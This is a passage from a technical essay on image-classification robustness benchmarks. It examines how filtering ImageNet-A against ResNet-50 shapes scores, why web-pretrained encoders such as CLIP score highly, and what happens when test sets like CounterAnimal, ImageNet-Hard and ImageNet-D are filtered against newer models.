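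The strict filter would explain the delay. It removed even the photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies in normal use but recognises in one crop out of ten. A slightly better network probably makes many of its gains on borderline photographs like these, which don't count towards its ImageNet-A score. It has to improve further before it starts to recognise the photographs that two ResNet-50s failed on in every crop.

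### Could filtering alone produce the steep rise?

The dragonfly counts allow a rough check that neither team made. About 11 percent of the pool survived the filter, so if all of the gain falls on those images, each extra point on the whole pool corresponds to about nine points on them.

This estimate is close to Taori and colleagues' figure of at least eight. If it is right, steady improvement on photographs in general would be enough to make ImageNet-A scores rise sharply, without any special progress on the hardest photographs.

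The match is only suggestive because Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet photographs, while the calculation uses a pool of dragonfly images from a wildlife website. A percentage point may not be equivalent across the two. The 11 percent comes from the strict filter, so it isn't ResNet-50's ordinary error rate. It also describes a single class. Peychev and colleagues count only 77 living things among the 200 classes, and the pools for manufactured objects, which relied on tags from sites such as Flickr, may have had very different survival rates.

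The final photographs were also selected by hand, so they are not a random sample of the survivors. If half of the surviving dragonflies were mislabelled or unclear, for example, the survival rate among usable photographs would be about 6 percent, and each point would correspond to about 17.

The figure of eight also depends on which classes are used to measure ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues used only the 200 classes that appear in ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers get 90 percent or more on those, which leaves at most ten points to gain. A model that rises from near zero to near 100 percent on ImageNet-A while gaining those ten points must average at least ten ImageNet-A points per point of ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on all 1,000 classes has more room to rise, so the same progress on ImageNet-A gives a lower ratio. Between the new ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 in the table above, each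 ImageNet point comes with about 2.5 points on ImageNet-A.

The arithmetic therefore shows that filtering can produce a rise of about the right size. It can't show that filtering produced all of it.

### Shared weaknesses, or a zero point set by one model?

Hendrycks and colleagues saw evidence that image classifiers share weaknesses. Taori and colleagues explained most of the bend as an artefact of filtering, and suggested that such tests may be hard only for the kind of model that existed when they were built. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the bend would not appear if models did not share errors.

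If classifiers made independent errors, an AlexNet with 57 percent accuracy on the pool would also score 57 percent on the kept set, and a plot of kept-set accuracy against pool accuracy would be a straight line. The line bends when each model is right on nearly everything that weaker models get right, because almost all of the photographs AlexNet classifies correctly are then ones the filter has removed.

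Mania and Sra's work helps explain why models' scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 fall along a straight line, while their scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-A do not. They prove that scores on two test sets must lie close to a line if the models' errors are nearly nested and the two sets are not too different. To measure the difference, they take the models three at a time and compare how often each mixed pattern of right and wrong answers, such as the first model being right and the other two wrong, occurs in each set. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, these frequencies fell by at most about 31 percent and rose by at most about 38 percent, apart from an allowance of less than one percentage point. Filtering makes the two sets too different, because the frequency of every pattern in which the filter model is right drops to zero. The proof then no longer guarantees a single line, even for models whose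 errors are perfectly nested.

*Trivial or impossible* (2021) calls the images at one end of the shared order "trivial", because every network tested gets them right, and those at the other end "impossible", because none does. Filtering with any of these networks would remove all the trivial images and keep all the impossible ones. The choice of filter model affects only which of the images in between are kept, and so determines how good a network must be to score above zero. If Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered with a more accurate network of the same kind, the flat part of the plot would presumably have extended further to the right.

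It is less clear what the shared weaknesses are. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues thought that networks relied too much on colour, texture and background. They had seen networks associate snow with shovels, for instance, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. When they changed the colours of a photograph that a network had confidently labelled "banana", the network classified it correctly. But training a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture, raised its ImageNet-A score by only 0.13 points. Taori and colleagues likewise found that robustness techniques applied to ResNet-50 had little effect on its score. If a single weakness caused most of the failures, at least one of these techniques would probably have helped more.

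Framing strongly affected ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A. The usual procedure resizes a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224-by-224 square. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged the ImageNet-A photographs further before cropping, and the score of a standard ResNet-50 rose from well under 1 percent to 14.58 percent with no change to its weights. A later model might therefore gain many points on ImageNet-A just by coping better with objects that are small in the frame. That is a real visual skill, but it is narrower than recognising objects in unusual forms, and Taesiri and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

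They also tried 36 combinations of zoom and position on each ImageNet-A photograph, and counted it as recognised if any one of them gave the right answer. ResNet-50 then reached 56 percent, ahead of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 at 47 percent and AlexNet at 31. Random guessing would score 18 percent under this rule, so these are not ordinary accuracies, but the ranking is still informative. ResNet-50 does worse than these three weaker networks on ImageNet-A with the usual framing, but when any of the 36 framings can count, it is ahead of them, as it is on ordinary photographs. Much of the disadvantage that filtering gave ResNet-50 evidently depended on the framing used during filtering.

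The early tests suggest that the photographs were hard for nearly every classifier with up to about 80 percent ImageNet accuracy, and that ResNet-50 determined where scores began to rise. But all of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, including the one first trained on Places365, and Andreassen and colleagues found that training on ImageNet makes models' errors more alike. The shared weaknesses may therefore be specific to networks trained on ImageNet.

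## Why do models pretrained on web data score so high on ImageNet-A?

OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and captions collected from the internet, without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reports that the best version scored 77.2 percent on ImageNet-A. On ordinary ImageNet photographs it scored 76.2 percent, about the same as ResNet-50.

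CLIP may score high on ImageNet-A because it is better at recognising things in general. It may be no better overall, but make different mistakes from ResNet-50. It may have trained on the test photographs or close copies of them. Or it may be better at recognising objects that are small in the frame, perhaps because it works at a higher resolution. More than one of these explanations can be true, so the question is how much each contributes.

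### From 77 to 93 percent

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that does the same with a caption. OpenAI trained both by contrastive pretraining, adjusting them on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs so that each picture's vector came closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other 32,767 captions. To classify a photograph zero-shot, without any labelled examples, a tester gives the text encoder the class names and picks the one whose vector best matches the picture's. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes the calculation as taking the dot product of the picture's vector with each name's vector and converting the results to probabilities.

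The table shows zero-shot scores for CLIP and some of its successors. All the figures except CLIP's come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Meta's encoder of that name. Size is the number of parameters in the image encoder, and input is the width of the square picture it receives.

| Model | Size | Input (pixels) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
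|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.3 billion | 336 | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 77.2% |
| SigLIP 2 B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.2% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.4% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP 2 L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 83.1% | 77.4% | 84.4% | 84.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 77.9% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| EVA-18B | 17.5 billion | 224 | 83.8% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 87.3% |
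| LiT-22B | 21.7 billion | 224 | 85.9% | 80.9% | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 1.1 billion | 384 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% |

The largest Perception Encoder scores slightly above the 90 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students. The set is still hard for small encoders. SigLIP 2 B, for example, is two points more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but 22 points less accurate on ImageNet-A.

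Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IronViT*, retested encoders with 0.3 to 0.42 billion parameters under a single protocol. On ImageNet-A, Perception Encoder L scored 90.2 percent, a SigLIP 2 model 85.6, and C-RADIOv4, which was trained to imitate several other encoders, 80.9. The team's own IronViT, also trained by imitation, scored 82.0. It was within 0.3 points of Perception Encoder L on ImageNet but eight points behind it on ImageNet-A. The team could not include DINOv3 because it is trained on images alone and has no text encoder to match them with class names. *DINOv3* (2025) instead tests the model's largest version, with 7 billion parameters, by fitting a simple classifier to its vectors.

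A model can score high without training on captions. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which trained on ImageNet's labels and 300 million extra images, reached 84.9 percent on ImageNet-A before CLIP appeared. The smaller EfficientNet-B7, trained on ImageNet alone, scored only 38.1 percent, though its ImageNet accuracy of 84.4 percent is eight points above CLIP's. The two EfficientNets also differ in size and resolution, but the high scorers all trained on large, varied collections of web pictures.

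### Were the test photographs in the training data?

Hendrycks and colleagues took the ImageNet-A photographs from public websites, so a model trained on web pictures might have trained on some of them. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images from 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2 percent, and the overlap rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points.

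Besides exact copies, a model might also benefit from training pictures that are merely very similar to the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing such pictures and training CLIP again. They started with LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web pictures, dropped redundant pictures to leave about 200 million, and then added ImageNet's training photographs.

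They measured how similar two pictures are by comparing the vectors a CLIP model assigns to them. For each ImageNet-A photograph, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the photograph. For ImageNet-A, this removed 138,852 pictures and left no LAION picture closer to a test photograph than its nearest match in ImageNet's training set.

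The retrained model scored 22.99 percent on ImageNet-A, compared with 23.33 percent before the removal. In a second run without the added ImageNet photographs, the score went from 21.68 to 21.63 percent. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, the same procedure removed 8.3 million pictures and lowered the score from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. So the procedure can detect a benefit from similar pictures when there is one.

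Near-duplicates were also very rare: the researchers found them for five of the 7,500 ImageNet-A photographs in LAION-400M, and for ten in ImageNet's own training set. Even if a model classified all five correctly because of the duplicates, its accuracy would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

This is good evidence against leaked test images as the main explanation, with two reservations. First, the retrained CLIP was a small version that classified fewer than a quarter of ImageNet-A's photographs correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much a model with a billion parameters, trained on billions of pictures, might gain from pictures similar to the test images. Second, many fairly similar pictures remained. The researchers counted about 1.1 million in the remaining LAION data that were just under the similarity limit for ImageNet-A, eight times as many as in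 ImageNet's training set. CLIP may therefore benefit from seeing many pictures of dragonflies in odd places, for example, even if none closely resembles a test photograph, though most people would call that learning rather than leakage.

The choice of web data affects ImageNet-A scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list scores for two CLIP models of the same design, one trained by OpenAI on its private collection and one trained on LAION-400M. The two are within one point of each other on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but on ImageNet-A, OpenAI's model scores 31.4 percent and the LAION model 21.6. OpenAI's collection included a filtered part of YFCC100M, a large set of Flickr photographs, and some of ImageNet-A's images also came from Flickr. Radford and colleagues found that training on the YFCC pictures alone gave much better recognition of birds and flowers than training on an equal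 number of OpenAI's other pictures. The YFCC pictures may explain some of the ten-point gap, but they made up only 3.7 percent of the collection, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the removal experiment on its unreleased data.

### How much comes from small objects and cluttered backgrounds?

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) compared ImageNet-A with ImageNet class by class in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* and found differences in the surroundings. ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, while some of ImageNet-A's lie on a shore. Foxes in ImageNet-A are often small, and other objects clutter the scene. The team then mapped which areas of 100 ImageNet-A photographs had most influenced a standard network's answer. In about 70 percent of the misclassified photographs, those areas did not overlap with the object.

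Ten volunteers next drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the team cropped the picture to the box. ResNet-50's score rose from zero to 25.2 percent. Because ResNet-50 had been the filter model, any new framing would probably have raised its score somewhat. But ResNeXt-101 (32×4d), which was not used in the filtering, gained even more, from 5.9 to 34.8 percent. The surroundings evidently hurt the accuracy of ImageNet-trained networks in general.

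Cropping removes the background and also enlarges the object, because the network stretches every input to a fixed size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the cropped objects at roughly their original size. It scored 16.9 percent, so about 17 of the 25 points came from removing the background and about eight from enlargement.

Enlargement helped most with tiny objects. In 868 photographs, the object spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the frame, and doubling the size of these crops raised ResNet-50's score from 7.6 to 27.5 percent. In another 2,140, the object spanned more than half of the frame, and doubling the size raised the score only from 11.9 to 13.8 percent. These large objects stayed hard after cropping, so something about the objects themselves, such as an unusual angle or a partial view, must have caused the failures.

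Locating the object before classifying it raises scores on ImageNet-A much more than increasing the image resolution does. When Li and colleagues retrained ResNeXt-101 to accept 800 by 600 pixel images, its score rose from 5.9 to 7.4 percent. When they built the same network into an object detector, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, it scored 22.3 percent.

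Taesiri and colleagues found that the objects are usually near the centre, so position is less of a problem than size. They cropped each photograph around nine locations at many levels of zoom, and accuracy was up to about 25 percentage points lower at the outer locations than at the central one. Zooming in on the centre raised the score of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, from 9.6 to 24.7 percent.

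Taesiri and colleagues extended their test from 36 framings to 324, enough for independent random guesses to be right at least once about 80 percent of the time. ResNet-50 still got only 66.7 percent, while CLIP, with 224-pixel input and one standard framing, got 71.3 percent. CLIP's lead must therefore involve more than picking the right part of the picture. Zooming in on the centre also didn't help CLIP, although it helped every ImageNet-trained network in the study.

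Resolution also has a modest effect on the web-trained models' scores. The 336-pixel version of CLIP scored about six points higher on ImageNet-A than the 224-pixel version did in tests by Taesiri and colleagues, but OpenAI had also trained the 336-pixel version for longer, and the two teams' test procedures may differ. Going from 224 to 336 pixels added 1.6 points to EVA-18B's score. LiT-22B reached 90.1 percent with only 224 pixels. High resolution seems to help smaller encoders most, and a large enough encoder can score high without it.

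### Different mistakes, or fewer?

By Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' figures, different mistakes alone would let a zero-shot CLIP model get about 46 percent of ResNet-50's ordinary ImageNet failures right.

That is well short of 77 percent, and the strict filter should lower it further, as it seems to have done for DenseNet-121, but CLIP's score goes up. Part of the rise probably comes from choosing among 200 fairly distinct classes rather than 1,000 with many similar dog breeds, but DenseNet-121 had the same advantage. It seems more likely that CLIP was better than ResNet-50 on the kind of photographs Hendrycks and colleagues collected before filtering.

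CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which is no higher than ResNet-50's, also understates what it can recognise. Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's vectors using ImageNet's labelled photographs, leaving the image encoder unchanged. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A. Evidently the encoder already supplied enough information for much higher ImageNet accuracy, and zero-shot CLIP lacked ImageNet's particular way of assigning pictures to classes.

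### Gains on sets that nobody filtered

If CLIP's advantage came only from not being the model used to filter the test set, it should disappear on photographs that were not filtered against ResNet-50. This can be tested on ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues give scores for ResNet-101, which is one point more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet. ResNet-101 is closely related to the filter model but is not the same model.

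| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 76.2% | −1.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 65.6% | 70.1% | +4.5 |
| ObjectNet | 36.6% | 72.3% | +35.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 4.5% | 77.2% | +72.7 |

CLIP is clearly better than ResNet-101 at recognising everyday objects in unusual settings. Its score on ObjectNet is nearly double ResNet-101's, and only about two points of that lead come from using ObjectNet's own class names. Filtering doesn't explain the rest. Neither does leakage of the test photographs into CLIP's training data, because OpenAI collected that data before the photographs existed.

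Its lead on ImageNet-A is twice as large. The filter's treatment of ResNet-like networks does not account for all of the excess, because filtering also enlarges genuine gains. Suppose one model gets 200 of 1,000 photographs wrong and a better one gets 100 wrong. Filtering out 760 photographs that both get right turns a gain of ten points into one of 42, but the better model makes half as many errors in both cases. The share of errors that the better model eliminates stays the same as long as the filter removes only photographs that both models get right, so it is a fairer measure than the gain in points for comparing a filtered set with an unfiltered one.

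The next table gives that share for CLIP against ResNet-101, and for the largest encoder in two families against the smallest.

| Comparison | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 to zero-shot CLIP | 4% more errors | 13% fewer | 56% fewer | 76% fewer |
| SigLIP 2 B to g | 31% fewer | 29% fewer | 55% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Perception Encoder B to G | 32% fewer | 30% fewer | 58% fewer | 80% fewer |

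On this measure, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are much closer together. Errors still fall about 20 points further on ImageNet-A in all three rows. The filter gives SigLIP 2 g no obvious advantage over SigLIP 2 B, since neither is related to ResNet-50, so much of the extra drop probably comes from the photographs. The larger encoders in both families also take larger input images, which helps with small objects. Hendrycks and colleagues picked clear pictures by hand, so fewer of the errors should come from faulty labels that no model can overcome.

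How much of CLIP's 77 percent reflects higher accuracy depends on the original pool of pictures. If CLIP makes x percent fewer errors than ResNet-101 on the whole pool, it must score at least x percent on the pictures that ResNet-101 gets wrong, even if all of its own errors are on those pictures. If ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 were filtered against ResNet-101, this minimum would be 56 percent for ObjectNet but only 13 percent for ImageNetV2. Any score above the minimum would come from CLIP failing on pictures that ResNet-101 gets right.

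ImageNet-A's pool may have been somewhere in between. Its photographs came from outside ImageNet, as ObjectNet's did, and ImageNet-trained networks tend to do worse on such pictures. But the filter removed 89 percent of the dragonflies, so most of that class was easy for ResNet-50. Running CLIP on all 81,413 dragonflies would answer the question for one class. It would also show how often CLIP fails on photographs that the filter removed, which can't be measured from ImageNet-A. Such failures are plausible, because Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was weak at telling apart flower species and car models.

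A gain on ImageNet-A is more suspect when it doesn't appear on other test sets. In Taesiri and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 both scored 75.75 percent on ImageNet, but ViT-B/32 scored nine points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and five points lower on ObjectNet. ViT-B/32 would look like the more robust network if ImageNet-A were the only test.

Similar gaps occur between recent encoders, where the filter is a less likely cause. Perception Encoder L is within half a point of SigLIP 2 L on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but almost five points ahead on ImageNet-A, despite a slightly lower input resolution. The lead may come from a real ability to recognize awkward wildlife photographs, or from training data that happened to suit them. It isn't evidence of better recognition in general, which would also have raised the model's scores more on the other sets.

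This affects rankings, because researchers often average ImageNet-A with other sets. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) averages it with four others, and Bolya and colleagues average six sets: the four in the tables above, ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Perception Encoder has a higher six-set average than SigLIP 2 at all three sizes. Without ImageNet-A, SigLIP 2 has the higher average at the smallest size (76.8 to 75.4 percent) and the middle size (83.2 to 82.9), and the two largest encoders tie at 85.4.

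## What happens when images are gathered around a newer model's failures?

CLIP scored 77 percent on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. If CLIP leads partly because the photographs weren't filtered against it, its lead should shrink or reverse on photographs chosen because CLIP does badly on them.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, the closest thing to a test set gathered around a newer model's failures, for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They argue that researchers overestimate CLIP's robustness because they test it on variants of ImageNet designed for ImageNet-trained models. Those variants expose the spurious cues a network picks up from ImageNet, but CLIP learned from images from across the web and may rely on other cues.

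The argument fits ImageNet-A better than some of the other variants. Wang and colleagues also count ObjectNet among the sets tailored to ImageNet models, but ObjectNet's photographs were chosen without using a model, and CLIP has a large lead on that set too.

### Polar bears on grass

The team downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs from iNaturalist of each animal, choosing animals that are also ImageNet classes. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear pictures by hand, then sorted the rest into 14 types of background, such as snow, grass, water and sky. A small CLIP model (a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M) classified the photographs, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. The team kept the animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, they put photographs with the model's best background in an easy group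 and those with its worst background in a hard group.

The resulting set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The small CLIP model recognised 97.6 percent of the polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent of those on grass.

Hard backgrounds tend to be rare on the web. The team looked through the 100 pictures that best matched each animal's name in LAION-5B, a larger collection of the same kind. In their counts for 44 animals, the easy background was more common for 36.

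Across all 45 animals, the small CLIP model's accuracy drops 30 points from the easy group to the hard group. The other CLIP models lose 7 to 24 points, and ImageNet-trained networks lose 8 to 20. Wang and colleagues conclude that these backgrounds have "limited influence" on ImageNet-trained networks. That seems too strong, since AlexNet loses 20 points and ResNet-50 loses 15.

Weaker models of both kinds tend to lose more accuracy, so it is fairer to compare models that do equally well on the easy group. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 both get about 85 percent of the easy photographs right, but on the hard ones the ViT-B/16 gets 75 percent and CLIP gets 70. The ImageNet-trained network does better on the hard photographs in most such pairs. One exception is OpenAI's largest ResNet-based CLIP, which does slightly worse than ResNet-50 on the easy group but slightly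 better on the hard one.

### Repeating the selection with ResNet-50

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeat the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead of CLIP to choose the backgrounds, and call the result CounterAnimal-I. The two models' best and worst backgrounds sometimes match. For vultures, both models do best when the bird is in the sky and worst when it is in a tree. For ostriches, both do best on bare ground, but CLIP does worst on water and ResNet-50 does worst on rocks.

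The table gives accuracy in percent on the easy and hard groups of each set, and the drop between them in points.

| Model | CounterAnimal: easy | hard | drop | CounterAnimal-I: easy | hard | drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose CounterAnimal) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 | 37.6 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 67.0 | 47.1 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 81.7 | 67.6 | 14.1 |
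| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, OpenAI | 86.4 | 73.1 | 13.2 | 84.1 | 71.6 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50 (chose CounterAnimal-I) | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 80.7 | 53.0 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 13.6 | 82.4 | 59.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-trained | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 85.1 | 66.6 | 18.4 |

Whether CLIP or ImageNet-trained models look more robust depends on which kind was used to choose the backgrounds. On CounterAnimal-I, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and ResNet-101 do about equally well on the easy group, but CLIP is eight points ahead on the hard group. On CounterAnimal, the same CLIP model is five points behind an ImageNet-trained network that matches it on the easy group.

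How the images were chosen matters much less for the strongest CLIP model in the table, which scored 77 percent on ImageNet-A. It still leads ResNet-101 by five points on CounterAnimal's hard group, which was chosen using a CLIP model, compared with 12 points on CounterAnimal-I's.

Each of the two models used to choose backgrounds loses 10 to 12 points more on its own set than on the other's. On average, the other 14 ImageNet-trained networks lose 7.6 points more on CounterAnimal-I than on CounterAnimal, while the other 27 CLIP models lose only about one point more on CounterAnimal than on CounterAnimal-I. One set may have backgrounds that are harder for every model, which would raise one figure and lower the other, so it is safer to average them. Averaged this way, a model loses about four extra points on a set chosen using another model of its kind, and about 11 on a set chosen using the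 model itself.

Some of the seven-point difference is luck. The groups average about 146 photographs, so chance can move a model's accuracy on one of them by about four points. Choosing the backgrounds where a model scored best and worst partly selects for good and bad luck, which exaggerates the drop between them. This is regression to the mean again, in groups of photographs rather than single items. With beavers, for example, the small CLIP model did 17 points worse on the hard background, but a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data did nine points better on it.

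The wording of the prompt also matters. Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds using only the prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name. When they averaged over 80 prompts instead, the small CLIP model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They take this as a sign that their procedure overfitted to the prompt more than to the particular model. But the drop also shrank by three to five points for three other CLIP models of the same design, so only part of the change is specific to the model used to choose the backgrounds.

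Training data probably explains why related models share weaknesses. In another experiment, the team paired each of nine kinds of object with one background colour in 80 percent of the training pictures, then changed the pairings in the test. They trained OpenAI's ViT-B/16 further on these pictures. With CLIP's contrastive method, its accuracy fell from 98 percent on familiar pairings to 21 percent on new ones. With ordinary labels, it fell from 95 to 1 percent, so the model depended heavily on colour under both methods. If models learn the cues in their data whatever the training method, filtering with one ImageNet-trained network will mostly find ImageNet's cues.

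### How far is this from ImageNet-A in reverse?

Wang and colleagues filtered CounterAnimal much less strictly than Hendrycks and colleagues filtered ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues judged every photograph separately and kept only failures. Wang and colleagues kept or dropped whole backgrounds, so the hard group still contains many photographs that the small CLIP model gets right. The CLIP model's score of 37 percent on that group partly reflects its ability, whereas ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A does not.

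The photographs are also easier because the team removed pictures in which the animal did not fill most of the frame during cleaning. Small objects are one of the main reasons ImageNet-trained networks do badly on ImageNet-A, and CounterAnimal has hardly any. The five-point lead over ResNet-101 therefore can't be compared directly with the 73-point lead on ImageNet-A, since the test sets differ in more than the filter model.

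Unfamiliar class names are a further problem for zero-shot CLIP, which is not trained on labelled examples of the classes. The small CLIP model recognised only 20 percent of echidnas on the background where it did better, and no minks on the background where it did worse. Failures like these may have little to do with the background.

Two later papers dispute that the backgrounds cause the drops. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes them mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar classes. For example, the easy flamingo photos have water in the background and the hard ones have sky, and a flamingo against the sky is usually flying. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal from its surroundings before classifying it. For some strong CLIP models the drop barely changed, staying at around 10 points for one and 6 for another.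 These objections weaken CounterAnimal as evidence about backgrounds, but they matter less for the choice of filter model, because the small CLIP model did badly on the hard groups whatever the cause.

### Images that one CLIP model failed 324 times

ImageNet-Hard is closer to ImageNet-A in method because Taesiri and colleagues selected individual images. They ran OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, with 224-pixel input, on six existing test sets and on deliberately corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs. They kept an image only if the model failed on all 324 combinations of zoom and position. After people checked the doubtful labels, 10,980 images remained.

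The pool included ImageNet-A, but CLIP recognised 98.45 percent of those photographs in at least one framing. Only about 116 of them could have entered the new set, where they would make up roughly 1 percent of the images. The filtering of ImageNet-A against ResNet-50 therefore puts that model at little disadvantage on the new set.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
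| CLIP ViT-L/14 (filter model for ImageNet-Hard) | 75.0% | 71.3% | 1.9% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-trained | 75.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-50 (filter model for ImageNet-A) | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 7.3% |

CLIP falls from first place on ImageNet-A to last on ImageNet-Hard. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores almost four times as high as CLIP on ImageNet-Hard, although CLIP is far better on every source set in the pool that Taesiri and colleagues tested. ResNet-50, which was last on ImageNet-A, returns to its usual place among the ImageNet-trained networks, which rank on ImageNet-Hard in the order of their ordinary accuracy.

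ResNet-50 is about level with CLIP on ImageNet and well behind it on the other sets, so its 14.7 percent must come from making different mistakes, not from higher accuracy. CLIP's 71 percent on ImageNet-A is much higher, which is some evidence that its lead there includes a real gain in ability. But the two filters differ in strictness and the image pools differ in content, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure the size of that gain.

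Close relatives of the filter model do badly. OpenAI's 336-pixel version of the same CLIP model scores 2.0 percent. A ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, a family of openly released CLIP models, scores 15.6 percent. It shares the filter model's design but not its training run, so the design evidently does not cause the heaviest penalty. Yet all 68 OpenCLIP models that the team tested scored below 16 percent, behind the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32, which a large OpenCLIP model easily beats on CounterAnimal. The test set therefore seems to penalize CLIP models in general, though less heavily.

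Labels may explain some of this. Part of the pool came from ImageNet, and networks trained on ImageNet have learned how its labellers tended to classify ambiguous pictures. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels are wrong, and these networks could be marked correct for giving some of those wrong labels.

An EfficientNet-L2 that takes 800-pixel images scored highest, at 39.0 percent. It was also among the high scorers on ImageNet-A. Because it did well both on images that ResNet-50 failed and on images that CLIP failed, its results are harder to explain by the choice of filter model.

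### What changes when several models do the filtering?

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *ImageNet-D* by filtering against four models. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of objects in odd settings or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised the objects in about 95 percent of these pictures. The team kept the pictures that this model, its 336-pixel version, a CLIP with a ResNet-50 design, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 all misclassified. They call these four "surrogate" models because they stand in for future models. After people checked the pictures, 4,835 remained.

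Models that weren't used to select the images also did badly. ImageNet-trained networks scored between 7 and 14 percent, and three other CLIP models scored about 22 percent. The CLIP models did better even though three of the four surrogates used for selection were CLIP models and only one was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

The filter narrowed CLIP's lead. CLIP ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet in these tests, at about 68 percent. CLIP makes 33 percent fewer errors than ResNet-101 on ObjectNet, but 11 percent fewer on ImageNet-D, where the filter worked against both kinds of model. ImageNet-D's pictures are artificial, so the filter may not explain the whole change, but it is hard to attribute CLIP's remaining lead to an advantage from the filter.

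Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of surrogates from one to eight and tested three models that took no part in the filtering: CLIP ViT-B/16 and two chatbots that accept pictures, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Their accuracy fell as the number of surrogates rose, though more slowly after the fourth. Each additional surrogate removes the pictures it can recognise, and a new model could probably have recognised many of those too. The surrogates always score zero, so the gap between them and other models shrinks as the other models' scores fall. With four surrogates, CLIP ViT-B/16 still scored about 22 points higher than they did.

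The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of surrogates from the effect of which models were used. Five of the eight candidates were CLIP models, and all three test models use CLIP-style image encoders; none is an ImageNet-trained network. Adding surrogates may also raise the share of faulty pictures, since a picture that doesn't show the object at all will fool the models however many are used.

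The chatbots' scores also need care because Zhang and colleagues gave them only two answers to choose from, the right class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. Guessing would score 50 percent. LLaVA got 49.7 percent and MiniGPT-4 got 72.0, compared with 79.3 and 88.8 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same two-choice format.

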